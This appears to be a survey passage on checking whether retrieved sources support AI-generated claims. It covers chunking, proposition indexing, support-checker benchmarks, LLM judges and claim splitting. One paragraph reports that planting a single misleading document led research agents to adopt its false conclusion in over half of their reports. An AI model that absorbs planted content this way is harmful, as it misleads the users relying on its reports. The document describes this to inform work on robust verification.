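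*When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of splitting documents, on collections of up to a million documents or more, and found that the methods needing more computation seldom beat simple cuts of about 512 tokens. Adding the document's title to each piece took little computation and worked well in many settings. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) compared 36 methods and also favoured a fairly simple one, which groups neighbouring paragraphs.

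### Propositions, sentences and passages

A system can also split its sources the way it splits an answer. In *Dense X Retrieval*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed indexing propositions, which they define as distinct pieces of meaning that make sense by themselves and can't be split further. For example, a passage about the Leaning Tower of Pisa yields one proposition for the tower's angle before the restoration, one for its current angle and one for its horizontal displacement. Each proposition uses the tower's full name, even where the passage has only "the tower".

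Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 split 42,000 passages into propositions and used the results to train a smaller model. That model then split all of English Wikipedia, 41 million passages, into 257 million propositions averaging 11 words each. They then tested four retrievers on five sets of factual questions. When a sentence or proposition matched a question, the system returned the passage that contained it, so all the results in the table are for passages. The table gives the percentage of questions whose answer appeared in the top five passages.

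| Retriever | Passage index | Sentence index | Proposition index |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 34.3 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| Contriever | 43.0 | 47.3 | 52.7 |
| DPR | 57.3 | 59.2 | 59.9 |
| GTR | 65.2 | 66.7 | 68.0 |

Propositions gave the best results with every retriever, but the gain was much smaller for DPR and GTR, which were trained on pairs of questions and relevant passages. The gain was largest for questions about people and things that Wikipedia rarely mentions.

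*Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later found almost the reverse. It compared six ways of splitting documents on six standard collections, using four embedding models. Propositions came last with every model, scoring 18% to 22% below paragraphs on average. Lost context seems to be the main reason, since scores rose by 16% to 27% when the embedding model processed the surrounding document before producing a vector for each proposition. Even then, propositions scored below paragraphs.

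Chen and colleagues' queries were short questions about single facts, whereas Zhou and colleagues' included arguments and forum questions about finance, on which propositions did especially badly. One of Zhou and colleagues' collections, SciFact, is the closest to attribution because its queries are scientific claims. On SciFact, propositions ranged from 6% worse than paragraphs to equally good. *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026) also found that the best size depends on the query, with pieces of 128 tokens working best for exam-style and fact-heavy questions and pieces of 2,048 tokens for research questions. For checking single facts, small units are reasonable but not clearly better than paragraphs, and they make the index several times larger.

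Other successors to Dense X combine text units of different sizes or connect propositions. *MixGR* (2024) compares the whole query with documents and with propositions, and parts of the query with propositions. *PropRAG* (2025) searches along paths of propositions, which may help when the evidence for a claim is spread over several places.

### When the search finds the wrong thing or nothing

Some claims are too obvious for any page to state. Nobody is likely to have written that Marta Lind was alive in May 1931, but a page about her discovering a comet that month supports the claim. A search for the claim's own words could miss that page, so the query has to be about something that would imply the claim.

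False claims may also lack evidence that directly contradicts them. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) discusses the claim that sharks may be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines. Fact-checkers refuted it without a source proving that this would not happen. Journalists usually begin by tracing where a claim came from, which is difficult if a language model made it up.

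Failing to find evidence for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false, so a system that deletes every claim it can't support will delete some true ones. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a widely used set of real-world claims, has separate labels for claims that the evidence refutes and claims without enough evidence, although many fact-checking organisations treat the second kind as refuted.

Retrieval can also fail more deceptively, by returning a passage on the right topic that lacks the needed fact. *The Case for Claim Difficulty Assessment in Automatic Fact Checking* (2021) describes a search on a claim about South Africa that returned a news transcript. The transcript appeared to support the claim but was about US law, although nothing in it stated this. For another claim, about families in Wisconsin and a Republican tax break, the search found no source that discussed both together. *CoVer* (2026)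 adds a second check that rejects an apparently supporting passage if it only quotes a rumour, concerns another person or time, or is merely related to the claim.

Giving a model irrelevant passages can be worse than giving it none. When Usmanova and colleagues tested language models on climate claims from social media, the models were less accurate with passages from a keyword search than with no passages.

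An outdated page can fully support a claim that is no longer true. If a company changed its chief executive last month, most pages will still name the former one, and a model's claim that the former chief executive runs the company will pass the AIS test against any of them. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) lists other reasons why sources disagree: one may be wrong, the wording may be ambiguous, or the facts may be uncertain. A newer page can settle who the chief executive is, but if experts disagree about a death toll, an accurate answer has to give the range of estimates.

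*Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) reports that models struggle to judge how reliable sources are and to resolve conflicts between them. People can exploit this weakness by publishing false material where AI systems will find it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues found that adding a single misleading document to the material available to research agents raised the share of reports that adopted its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7% on average.

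### One supporting source, or no contradiction

When sources conflict, the verdict on a claim depends on the rule for combining them. A permissive rule accepts the claim if at least one retrieved passage supports it. A restrictive rule also requires that no credible retrieved passage contradicts it.

Suppose a system checks whether Marta Lind discovered her comet on 4 May 1931 and finds three invented sources.

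| Source | What it contains | Relation to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The observatory's history | Discovery on 4 May 1931 | Supports it |
| A national encyclopedia | Discovery on 14 May 1931 | Contradicts it |
| A newspaper from June 1931 | A report on the comet, with no discovery date | Neither |

Here *S* = 1 and *C* = 1. Under the permissive rule, the system accepts the claim and cites the observatory, so the reader never learns about the other date. Under the restrictive rule, it doesn't count the claim as supported, even though the observatory may well be right. A system could perhaps make the claim supportable by removing the day, since both sources give May 1931.

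The permissive rule is closer to attribution as the AIS test defines it, because the observatory's history supports the claim regardless of what the encyclopedia contains. The restrictive rule partly tests whether the claim is true, and it requires the system to decide which sources are credible.

Retrieving more pages makes the permissive rule more likely to accept a false claim and the restrictive rule more likely to reject a true one. Suppose that each credible page has a 5% chance of giving a wrong date, independently of the others. If the claim is true, the chance that at least one of ten pages contradicts it, causing the restrictive rule to reject it, is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the claim is false and each page has a 5% chance of repeating that particular error, the permissive rule has the same 40% chance of accepting it. With three pages, both figures fall to about 14%. Real pages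 often copy from each other, so ten pages may amount to far fewer independent sources. A single planted page can also make the permissive rule accept a false claim or, if the page looks credible, make the restrictive rule reject a true one.

BAFE is permissive in practice because it accepts a fact as soon as a Wikipedia page supports it, without checking for contradictions elsewhere. *ElementCheck* (2026) is restrictive because it requires the search results to support every part of a claim and contradict none. If any part has evidence on both sides, the claim is inconclusive. *FactReview* (2026), a system for reviewing scientific papers, lets users choose how many of its checks must find enough support, from one to all. Even the most lenient setting blocks a claim with an unresolved contradiction.

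A checker that can only label claims supported or unsupported can't distinguish a disputed claim from one that no source mentions. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) therefore requires a separate verdict of conflicting evidence when some passages support a claim and others contradict it. *ArbGraph* (2026) tries to resolve conflicts before the model writes its answer, while EvidentialRAG keeps the disagreement and passes it on as uncertainty.

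A claim can be misleading even when the evidence supports it and nothing contradicts it. AVeriTeC's guidelines give the example "Alice has never lost an election", where the evidence is that Alice has only ever run unopposed. Annotators have to label this claim as cherry-picking.

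## Judging whether a passage supports a claim

A support checker decides whether any retrieved passage supports a claim well enough to cite. Researchers also use support checkers to compute most automatic citation scores, so a checker's mistakes can affect both a system's answers and their measured quality.

### What a support checker takes in and returns

A support checker takes a passage and a claim and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. The system treats the claim as supported if the score passes a threshold, most often 0.5. The checker should judge support from the passage alone, regardless of whether the claim is true. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) merges the NLI labels "contradiction" and "neutral" into "unsupported" because contradictions were rare in its data.

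Some checkers accept only short inputs. The usual solution is to cut a long document into chunks of whole sentences, score the claim against each chunk and keep the highest score, as *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) does. The number of checks grows quickly. Tang, Laban and Durrett count 26 to 41 atomic facts in a biography of 110 to 150 words, so comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

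### The auto-AIS score

The AIS test relies on human annotators, which is too slow for routine use. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, therefore introduced an automatic approximation called auto-AIS:

auto-AIS(*y*, *A*) = average over sentences *s* in *y* of [ maximum over passages *e* in *A* of NLI(*e*, *s*) ]

Here *y* is the text, *A* is the set of evidence passages, and NLI(*e*, *s*) is an NLI model's probability that passage *e* entails sentence *s*. The system decontextualizes each sentence, takes its highest NLI score across the passages, and averages these scores over all sentences in the text.

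Suppose an answer about Marta Lind, the invented astronomer, has three sentences, and the search has found two passages. Passage A, from the observatory's history, covers the sisters' work there and the discovery of the comet in 1931. Passage B, from a journal index, lists the orbit Lind published for the comet in 1932. The scores in this example are also invented.

| Sentence | Passage A | Passage B | Highest score | A and B joined |
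|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta Lind ran an observatory with her sister Ida. | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Marta Lind discovered a comet in 1931 and published its orbit in 1932. | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Marta Lind's comet was visible to the naked eye. | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The auto-AIS score is (0.95 + 0.12 + 0.10) / 3, or 0.39.

A common variant first turns each probability into a yes or no. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022), for instance, counts a score of at least 0.5 as support. In the earlier example, one sentence in three would pass. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) compared both variants with human labels and found that the yes-or-no version matched them significantly better.

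### Claims that need two passages

Passages A and B together fully support the second sentence about Lind, since A gives the discovery and B gives the orbit. But neither passage supports the whole sentence alone, so when the checker reads them separately, the sentence scores about as low as the third, which has no support. If the checker reads both passages together, the second sentence scores 0.93 and the average rises to 0.66.

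Taking the maximum can also make the score too high, because each extra passage is another chance for the model to give a high score to a passage that doesn't support the claim. *Atomic Fact Decomposition Helps Attributed Question Answering* (2024) makes a similar criticism and adds a stricter measure, which joins the snippets found for the separate facts in a clause and passes the clause only if the joined text supports all of it.

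Another solution is to split the second sentence into one claim about the discovery and one about the orbit, which can then have different sources. This doesn't work if the claim is an inference. For example, a birth year on one page and a discovery date on another may together show that Lind discovered the comet before she turned 30, but that claim can't be split into parts that either page supports alone.

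Tang, Laban and Durrett also take the maximum over documents, assuming that each supported claim can be confirmed by a single document. They acknowledge that the datasets they studied don't require combining documents.

### NLI models and purpose-built checkers

Tang, Laban and Durrett argue that standard NLI datasets don't reflect the difficulty of checking a language model's answers, where one sentence may contain several facts and the evidence for each may be spread across a document. In their example, a model summarised an interview by writing that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the interview disagreed only about labor. To detect this error, a checker has to assess the claims about weather and labor separately and combine remarks by two speakers.

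They therefore created training data with these difficulties built in. Their first method starts from a claim written by a person:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the fact that Lind discovered her comet before she turned 30, they could be "Lind was born in 1903" and "Lind discovered the comet in 1931".
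3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all these sentences in other words but does not state the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes more documents, each with one sentence left out. Without the birth year, the document no longer shows that Lind was under 30, so it fails to support the whole claim. GPT-4 checks that the fact doesn't follow from what is left.

The researchers then pair each document with smaller claims made from some of the facts. The document without the birth year still supports a claim about Lind's other achievements, so the same text is a positive example for one claim and a negative one for another. A model trained on such pairs can't succeed by checking only whether the claim and the document share a topic.

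The second method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises each third of a document in one sentence. The researchers delete the document's sentences one at a time and use a model to determine which facts in the summary still have support. They also pair each summary with the other two thirds of the document, which may support the same facts less directly.

The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing NLI dataset and trained several small models, the best of which has 770 million parameters. They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten human-labeled datasets (now eleven). The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so a checker that accepts everything gets 50%.

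| Checker | Type | Balanced accuracy | Cost of about 13,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed, 11 billion parameters | NLI model | 61.0% | $7.39 |
| AlignScore | Purpose-built | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck | Purpose-built | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Prompted language model | 74.1% | $165 |
| GPT-4 | Prompted language model | 75.3% | $107 |

MiniCheck almost matched GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost, without first splitting claims into atomic facts. But it returns only a score, so a user can't tell which part of a claim caused it to be rejected. The NLI model in the first row, which RARR uses for auto-AIS, did well on some datasets (87.2% on one) but was close to chance on several others.

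### Language models as judges

The third option is to ask a general language model whether the passage supports the claim. On scientific claims, this now works much better than using an NLI model. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) compared an NLI model with three open language models. When a language model and the NLI model disagreed, the language model was right in 76% to 78% of cases and the NLI model in 12% to 14%.

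The comparison with purpose-built checkers depends partly on the quality of the test labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 datasets and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the claim and the article used different names for Manchester United, "Red Devils" and "United", so the label depended on whether the annotator knew the nickname. After the researchers corrected or removed these examples, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth.

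Seo and colleagues also found that including nine worked examples in the prompt improved nearly all the language models. With these examples, the best model, OpenAI's o1, had a macro F1 score of 88.7, compared with 81.2 for MiniCheck. (Macro F1 runs from 0 to 100 and weights supported and unsupported claims equally.) The gap was 3.4 points on examples from LLM-AggreFact but 15.8 on CoverBench, a dataset that requires more complex reasoning, for instance about financial tables. The researchers also raised a small checker's CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0 by training the 8-billion-parameter model on claims that required combining several documents.

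In 2026, several companies released decision models, which return one of a fixed set of answers with a probability and write no text. They are now the leading single models on LLM-AggreFact. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that the best published average on 15 November 2026 was 79.5%. Their product, which combines three models, also scored 79.5%. Progress has been uneven, and the leading systems all score about 60% on one dataset, ExpertQA.

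Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, tested a decision model called Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Jev scored 73.3% and Astra 73.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Checking 1,000 claims cost about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with Astra, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra. Higher reasoning effort made little difference to Astra's results.

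### An audit of eight scorers

A checker's average score over many datasets doesn't show whether it will work on a particular one. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested this with eight automatic scorers in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*. Their main test set was 1,610 examples from AttributionBench, which combines four datasets where people judged whether the cited evidence supports a sentence from a generated answer. They also used HAGRID, a separate dataset of 2,150 examples.

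Four of the scorers measure only how similar the claim and the evidence are. One counts shared words, two compare embeddings (MiniLM and MPNet), and one blends shared words with MiniLM. BERTScore also measures similarity, but it compares the texts token by token, using vectors that depend on context. The other three are MiniCheck and two NLI models. One NLI model was trained on MNLI, a general dataset, and the other's training included FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

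The researchers compared the scorers by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counted as half. A perfect scorer gets 1, and random scoring gets 0.5 on average. Suppose two supported claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and two unsupported ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The supported claim scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Calculating AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, so it can be used to compare scorers with different scales.

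| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.634 | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.539 | 0.752 |
| MiniLM | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.800 | 0.608 | 0.719 |
| MPNet | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.779 | **0.618** | 0.750 |
| Blend | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.828 | 0.603 | 0.722 |
| BERTScore | 0.692 | **0.909** | **0.838** | 0.569 | 0.793 |
| NLI (MNLI) | **0.904** | 0.531 | 0.822 | 0.565 | **0.800** |
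| NLI (FEVER) | 0.897 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.608 | 0.787 |
| MiniCheck | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.783 | 0.577 | 0.791 |

The MNLI model was the best scorer on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but was barely better than chance on the long answers in LFQA. BERTScore was best on LFQA but second worst on AttributedQA. Ding and colleagues called a scorer portable if it stayed within the 95% confidence interval of the best scorer on all four AttributionBench datasets, but none did.

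They also calculated each scorer's regret, the gap between its AUROC and that of the best scorer on the same dataset. MiniCheck had the lowest average regret, 0.044, although it was not the best on any of the five datasets. It is probably the safest of the eight if they can't be tested first. Choosing the scorer with the best average on three datasets and using it on the fourth worked much worse, with an average regret of 0.172. When AttributedQA was the fourth dataset, for instance, this rule selected BERTScore, which scored 0.692 there, while the MNLI model scored 0.904.

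Long evidence may explain part of the MNLI model's failure. The evidence averages 103 words in AttributedQA and 321 in LFQA, and HAGRID, where the model did well, has long answers but short evidence. But length can't explain all of it. Among examples with 89 to 180 words of evidence, the model scored 0.934 on AttributedQA and 0.597 on ExpertQA, and doubling the amount of text it could read did not help on LFQA. Not all NLI models fail on LFQA, since the FEVER model scored 0.720.

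BERTScore did well on LFQA, but it isn't a good test of support in general. On VitaminC, a set of short claims that includes small edits to facts, it scored only 0.596, while the FEVER model scored 0.894. Changing one date or number can make a claim false while leaving most of its words the same.

Ding and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight datasets from LLM-AggreFact, leaving out those that overlapped with AttributionBench. MiniCheck was best on four, but three other scorers were each best on at least one. The MNLI model's scores ranged from 0.494 to 0.946.

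Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, judged 480 examples from AttributionBench and did not fail the way the MNLI model did.

| Dataset | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best of the eight scorers |
|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| LFQA | 0.878 | 0.909 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.794 | 0.838 |
| ExpertQA | 0.731 | 0.618 |

The judge's clearest advantage was on ExpertQA, where every other scorer was weak. But it cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers and could give the same example different scores on different runs. The researchers also got no valid score for 72 of the 480 examples and left these out of the results, which may have made the judge look better than it was. When they gave each of these examples a neutral score of 0.5, its AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.03 on every dataset.

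Agreement between two language models is not enough to show that a judge is reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled 160 of the examples and agreed closely with each other (agreement score 0.83) but much less with the human labels (about 0.47).

Ding and colleagues recommend testing several scorers on a labelled sample of the data they will be used on. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that groups can run on their own computers. Its developers tested MiniCheck on 120 human-labelled answers before using it. This small test revealed the checker's limits, with an AUROC of 0.950 on question answering, the task they needed it for, but only 0.708 and 0.723 on two other tasks.

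### Whether checking citations needs a frontier model

Deep-research systems search the web and write long reports with many citations. Checking every citation with the most expensive model would be costly, especially if the verdicts also serve as a training signal. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested whether cheaper models could verify the citations instead.

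They generated a report on 25 topics, from Amtrak to Antarctic penguins, and extracted 624 claim-citation pairs. They had altered about 60% of the claims in 19 ways. Some changes introduced a wrong date, number, name or place. Others negated a claim, swapped cause and effect, exaggerated a figure, or mixed true and false details. Some citations led to real pages on the wrong subject.

Each judge had to decide separately whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. One altered claim described Taylor series, a tool from calculus, as finite sums. The cited textbook covers Taylor series, so it is relevant, but it defines them as infinite sums and therefore doesn't support the claim.

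Six language models proposed the reference labels. A person reviewed all 1,248 decisions and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. The eight judges were models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted citations that were good with the share of good citations that the judge accepted. Costs are relative to the cheapest model.

| Judge | Relative cost | F1, relevance | F1, support |
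|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | **0.908** | 0.710 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0.746 | 0.708 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | **0.750** |

On this test, a frontier model was not clearly needed. The cheap GPT-5-mini was best at judging relevance. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score for support, but the confidence intervals of all eight judges overlapped. The judges may still differ in quality, because the page supported the claim in only 18.4% of the pairs, or about 115, which could be too few to reveal real differences.

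The two models with the highest scores, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, had also helped propose the labels, which may have favoured them. On the disputed cases, where a person had chosen the label, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini led on support with 0.780, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.672. All the claims came from a single report, so the ranking could differ on other material.

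The judges were good at catching altered claims. They rejected about 86% of those with the subtlest changes and almost all of the negated ones. Their main weakness was that they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that the page supported, depending on the judge.

### Too strict or too lenient

Checkers are often too strict in other tests as well. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, includes a manual inspection of 150 errors that five checkers made on claims drawn from the papers themselves. In 55% of them, the checker had found the right passage but rejected the claim because the passage did not repeat a small detail, such as an exact count. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026), overcaution was the most common error on scientific claims, but on LLM-AggreFact the checker most often went wrong by relying on words shared by the claim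 and the passage.

Checkers with the same accuracy can tend to make different mistakes. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared a decision model from Perplexity with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 2,675 answers written from supplied sources. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%. Perplexity's model missed 31.5% of the answers with unsupported content and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the answers without any. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%.

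A lenient checker can leave the reader with a citation that doesn't support the claim, while a strict one may lead a revision system to delete or rewrite a sentence that was fine. Which mistake is worse depends on how the system uses the checker's verdict.

False alarms are especially common when most claims are supported. Hobbs and Hinson's system accepts 81.9% of supported claims and catches 77.2% of unsupported ones, averaged over the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. One of its decision models, used alone, accepts 89.1% and catches 66.6%. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 claims are supported. At these rates, the full system would catch 77 of the 100 unsupported claims but also reject 163 supported ones, so about two thirds of its rejections would be mistakes. The single model would catch 67 and wrongly reject 98, which is ten fewer unsupported claims caught and 65 fewer supported claims rejected.

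## How the size of a claim changes the verdict

A support checker can judge a whole sentence or each of its sub-claims. The choice affects both an answer's score and how often the checker's verdicts are right.

### One answer, three scores

Suppose an answer has four sentences that contain ten sub-claims, and the sources fail to support two of them.

| Sentence | Sub-claims | Unsupported | Is the whole sentence supported? |
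|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Eight of the ten sub-claims have support, so the answer scores 80% by sub-claim. Only two of the four sentences have full support, so it scores 50% by sentence. Judged as a whole, the answer fails and scores 0%. Published measures use all three levels: FActScore counts sub-claims, Gao and colleagues' citation recall counts sentences, and the FACTS Leaderboard counts whole answers.

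Only the sentence score depends on where the errors are. It would rise to 75% if both unsupported sub-claims were in sentence 3.

### How checking errors add up

So far the example assumes a perfect checker. Suppose instead that a checker accepts each supported sub-claim with probability 0.95, that its mistakes are independent, and that a claim passes only if all its sub-claims pass. A fully supported claim with *n* sub-claims then passes with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 90% for two sub-claims, 81% for four and 60% for ten. The checker would therefore reject almost one in five fully supported claims with four sub-claims.

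The same rule also makes it harder for a partly unsupported claim to pass. Suppose the checker accepts 95% of supported sub-claims and wrongly accepts 20% of unsupported ones. A claim with three supported sub-claims and one unsupported one then passes with probability 0.95³ × 0.20, or 17%, so the checker rejects 83% of such claims.

Whether splitting helps depends on how well the checker handles the undivided claim. With splitting, its balanced accuracy on these four-part claims is the average of 81% and 83%, or 82%. If it read whole claims and accepted 90% of the fully supported ones, but also 40% of those with one unsupported part, its balanced accuracy would be 75%, and splitting would improve it. If those rates were 92% and 20%, its balanced accuracy would be 86%, and splitting would reduce it.

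Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A passage that leads a checker to misjudge one sub-claim will often lead it to misjudge the next, so the loss is probably smaller than 0.95ⁿ implies. A majority vote would reduce the loss further, but it would also pass a claim with three supported parts and one unsupported part, which the AIS test would fail.

### The case for and against splitting

The main argument for splitting claims is that a checker can miss an error in a mostly correct sentence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports in its error analysis that when the splitter did not divide a statement with several parts, the checker sometimes accepted it on evidence for only some of those parts. Splitting also shows where the error is, which a single score for the whole claim does not.

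One argument against splitting is that sub-claims lose context. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) gives the example of an answer about the factors that will affect the success of the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter jet. A splitter turned part of the answer into "Another factor is its ability to meet the needs of the Russian military", which leaves out what it is a factor in.

Splitting a claim can also remove the connection between two facts. A claim that a company cut jobs because its sales fell may become one claim about jobs and another about sales. A source could support both without showing that the fall in sales caused the job cuts, and the original claim would wrongly pass.

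Finally, each sub-claim needs its own check and often its own search, which adds work and gives the system more chances to make a mistake.

### Splitting with the same document

In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett tested the effect of claim size using LLM-AggreFact, their collection of human-labelled claims. They split each claim into atomic facts, usually two to four, and checked each fact against the same document as the whole claim. A claim passed only if all its facts passed. One of the ten datasets already consisted of atomic facts, so they left it unchanged. The table gives balanced accuracy.

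| Checker | Whole claims | Split claims | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 75.6% | +0.3 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | 69.1% | +1.2 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 71.5% | +1.1 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7% | 73.3% | −1.4 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 64.6% | −1.9 |
| SummaC-CV | 62.1% | 58.8% | −3.3 |

Splitting sentences into single facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on the smaller checkers. It multiplied the time and cost by two to four, depending on the dataset, and raised GPT-4's total bill from $107 to $212. The researchers advise against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy, except in retrieval, where a search for one fact may find a passage that a search for the whole sentence would miss.

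MiniCheck's own loss is perhaps unsurprising, because its training data taught it to check several facts at once.

### Weak checkers, strong checkers and long texts

Hu and colleagues tried to find out why earlier studies disagreed about splitting claims. They used three splitters, VeriScore, WiCE and FActScore, each named after the paper that introduced it, and ran a separate search for each sub-claim. The table gives balanced accuracy for two of their four datasets. The WiCE dataset contains Wikipedia claims averaging 34 tokens, and FELM contains ChatGPT answers averaging 67.

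| Dataset and checker | Not split | VeriScore | WiCE splitter | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| WiCE, MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| FELM, MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| FELM, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

The researchers combined the sub-claims' scores using the harmonic mean. Low scores pull it down more than they would an ordinary average. A claim passes if the result is above 0.5. If three sub-claims score 0.9 and the fourth scores 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.3 and the claim fails. If the fourth scores 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the claim passes, although a rule requiring every sub-claim to pass would reject it.

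On WiCE, two of the three splitters slightly helped AlignScore, which was close to chance, while all three hurt the much stronger MiniCheck. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and harm strong ones. The FELM results support this less clearly, because VeriScore raised the balanced accuracy of both checkers by about two points. However, splitting raised MiniCheck's F1 from 48.1 to about 68 and lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 71.6 to between 54.3 and 69.4.

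Their explanation is a trade-off. Let *A*(*k*) be a checker's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*. The original text has complexity *k*ₒ and an average sub-claim has the lower complexity *k*_d. With one search, which goes wrong with probability *e*, the accuracy without splitting is

*A*(*k*ₒ) × (1 − *e*).

With splitting it is

*A*(*k*_d) × (1 − *E*),

where *E* combines the errors of the splitter with those of all the searches. Splitting helps if the gain from simpler claims outweighs the extra errors. A strong checker handles complex claims nearly as well as simple ones, so it has little to gain. Hu and colleagues did not measure *e* or *E*, so the formulas describe their explanation but don't test it.

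They tested whether longer texts benefit more. They combined sentences from Bing Chat answers into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of pieces. The table gives some of the F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Sentences in the text | Not split | Best result | Split into nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 (not split) | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 (three or four pieces) | 0.79 |
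| 9 | 0.62 | 0.73 (six pieces) | 0.62 |

Splitting hurt single sentences but helped texts of five or nine sentences. The pieces that worked best averaged about one and a half sentences, which is much longer than an atomic fact.

In another experiment on length, the researchers added the preceding sentences to each WiCE claim. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy without splitting fell from 80.0% to 55.5%, and splitting the longer claims raised it by at most one point. This evidence is weaker because the researchers kept the original claims' labels, some of which may have been wrong for the longer text.

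Some of the harm came from bad splits. Hu and colleagues had a model list the errors in each split and then correct them. On FELM with GPT-4o-mini as the checker, this raised balanced accuracy with FActScore's splits from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% without splitting. VeriScore, which makes fewer and larger claims, gained only one point. Newer splitters may do less damage, since Kartáč and colleagues found problems in only 9% of Gemini 3 Flash's splits, and most were minor.

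### Fitting the size of a claim to the checker

If checkers differ in how much they can handle at once, a system could adjust the size of its claims to the checker it uses. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure size as atomicity:

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim)

A claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, a claim with two facts has 1, and a claim with four has 2. To get claims of known sizes, the researchers took the human-checked atomic facts from FActScore and repeatedly merged them in pairs, up to 16 facts per claim.

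They then measured each checker's confidence, defined as the absolute difference between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". Confidence had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy in their tests, and it can be computed without human labels. When the checkers were given retrieved passages, Llama 3 8B was most confident on single facts, an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model on claims with two facts, and a fine-tuned T5 model on claims with four.

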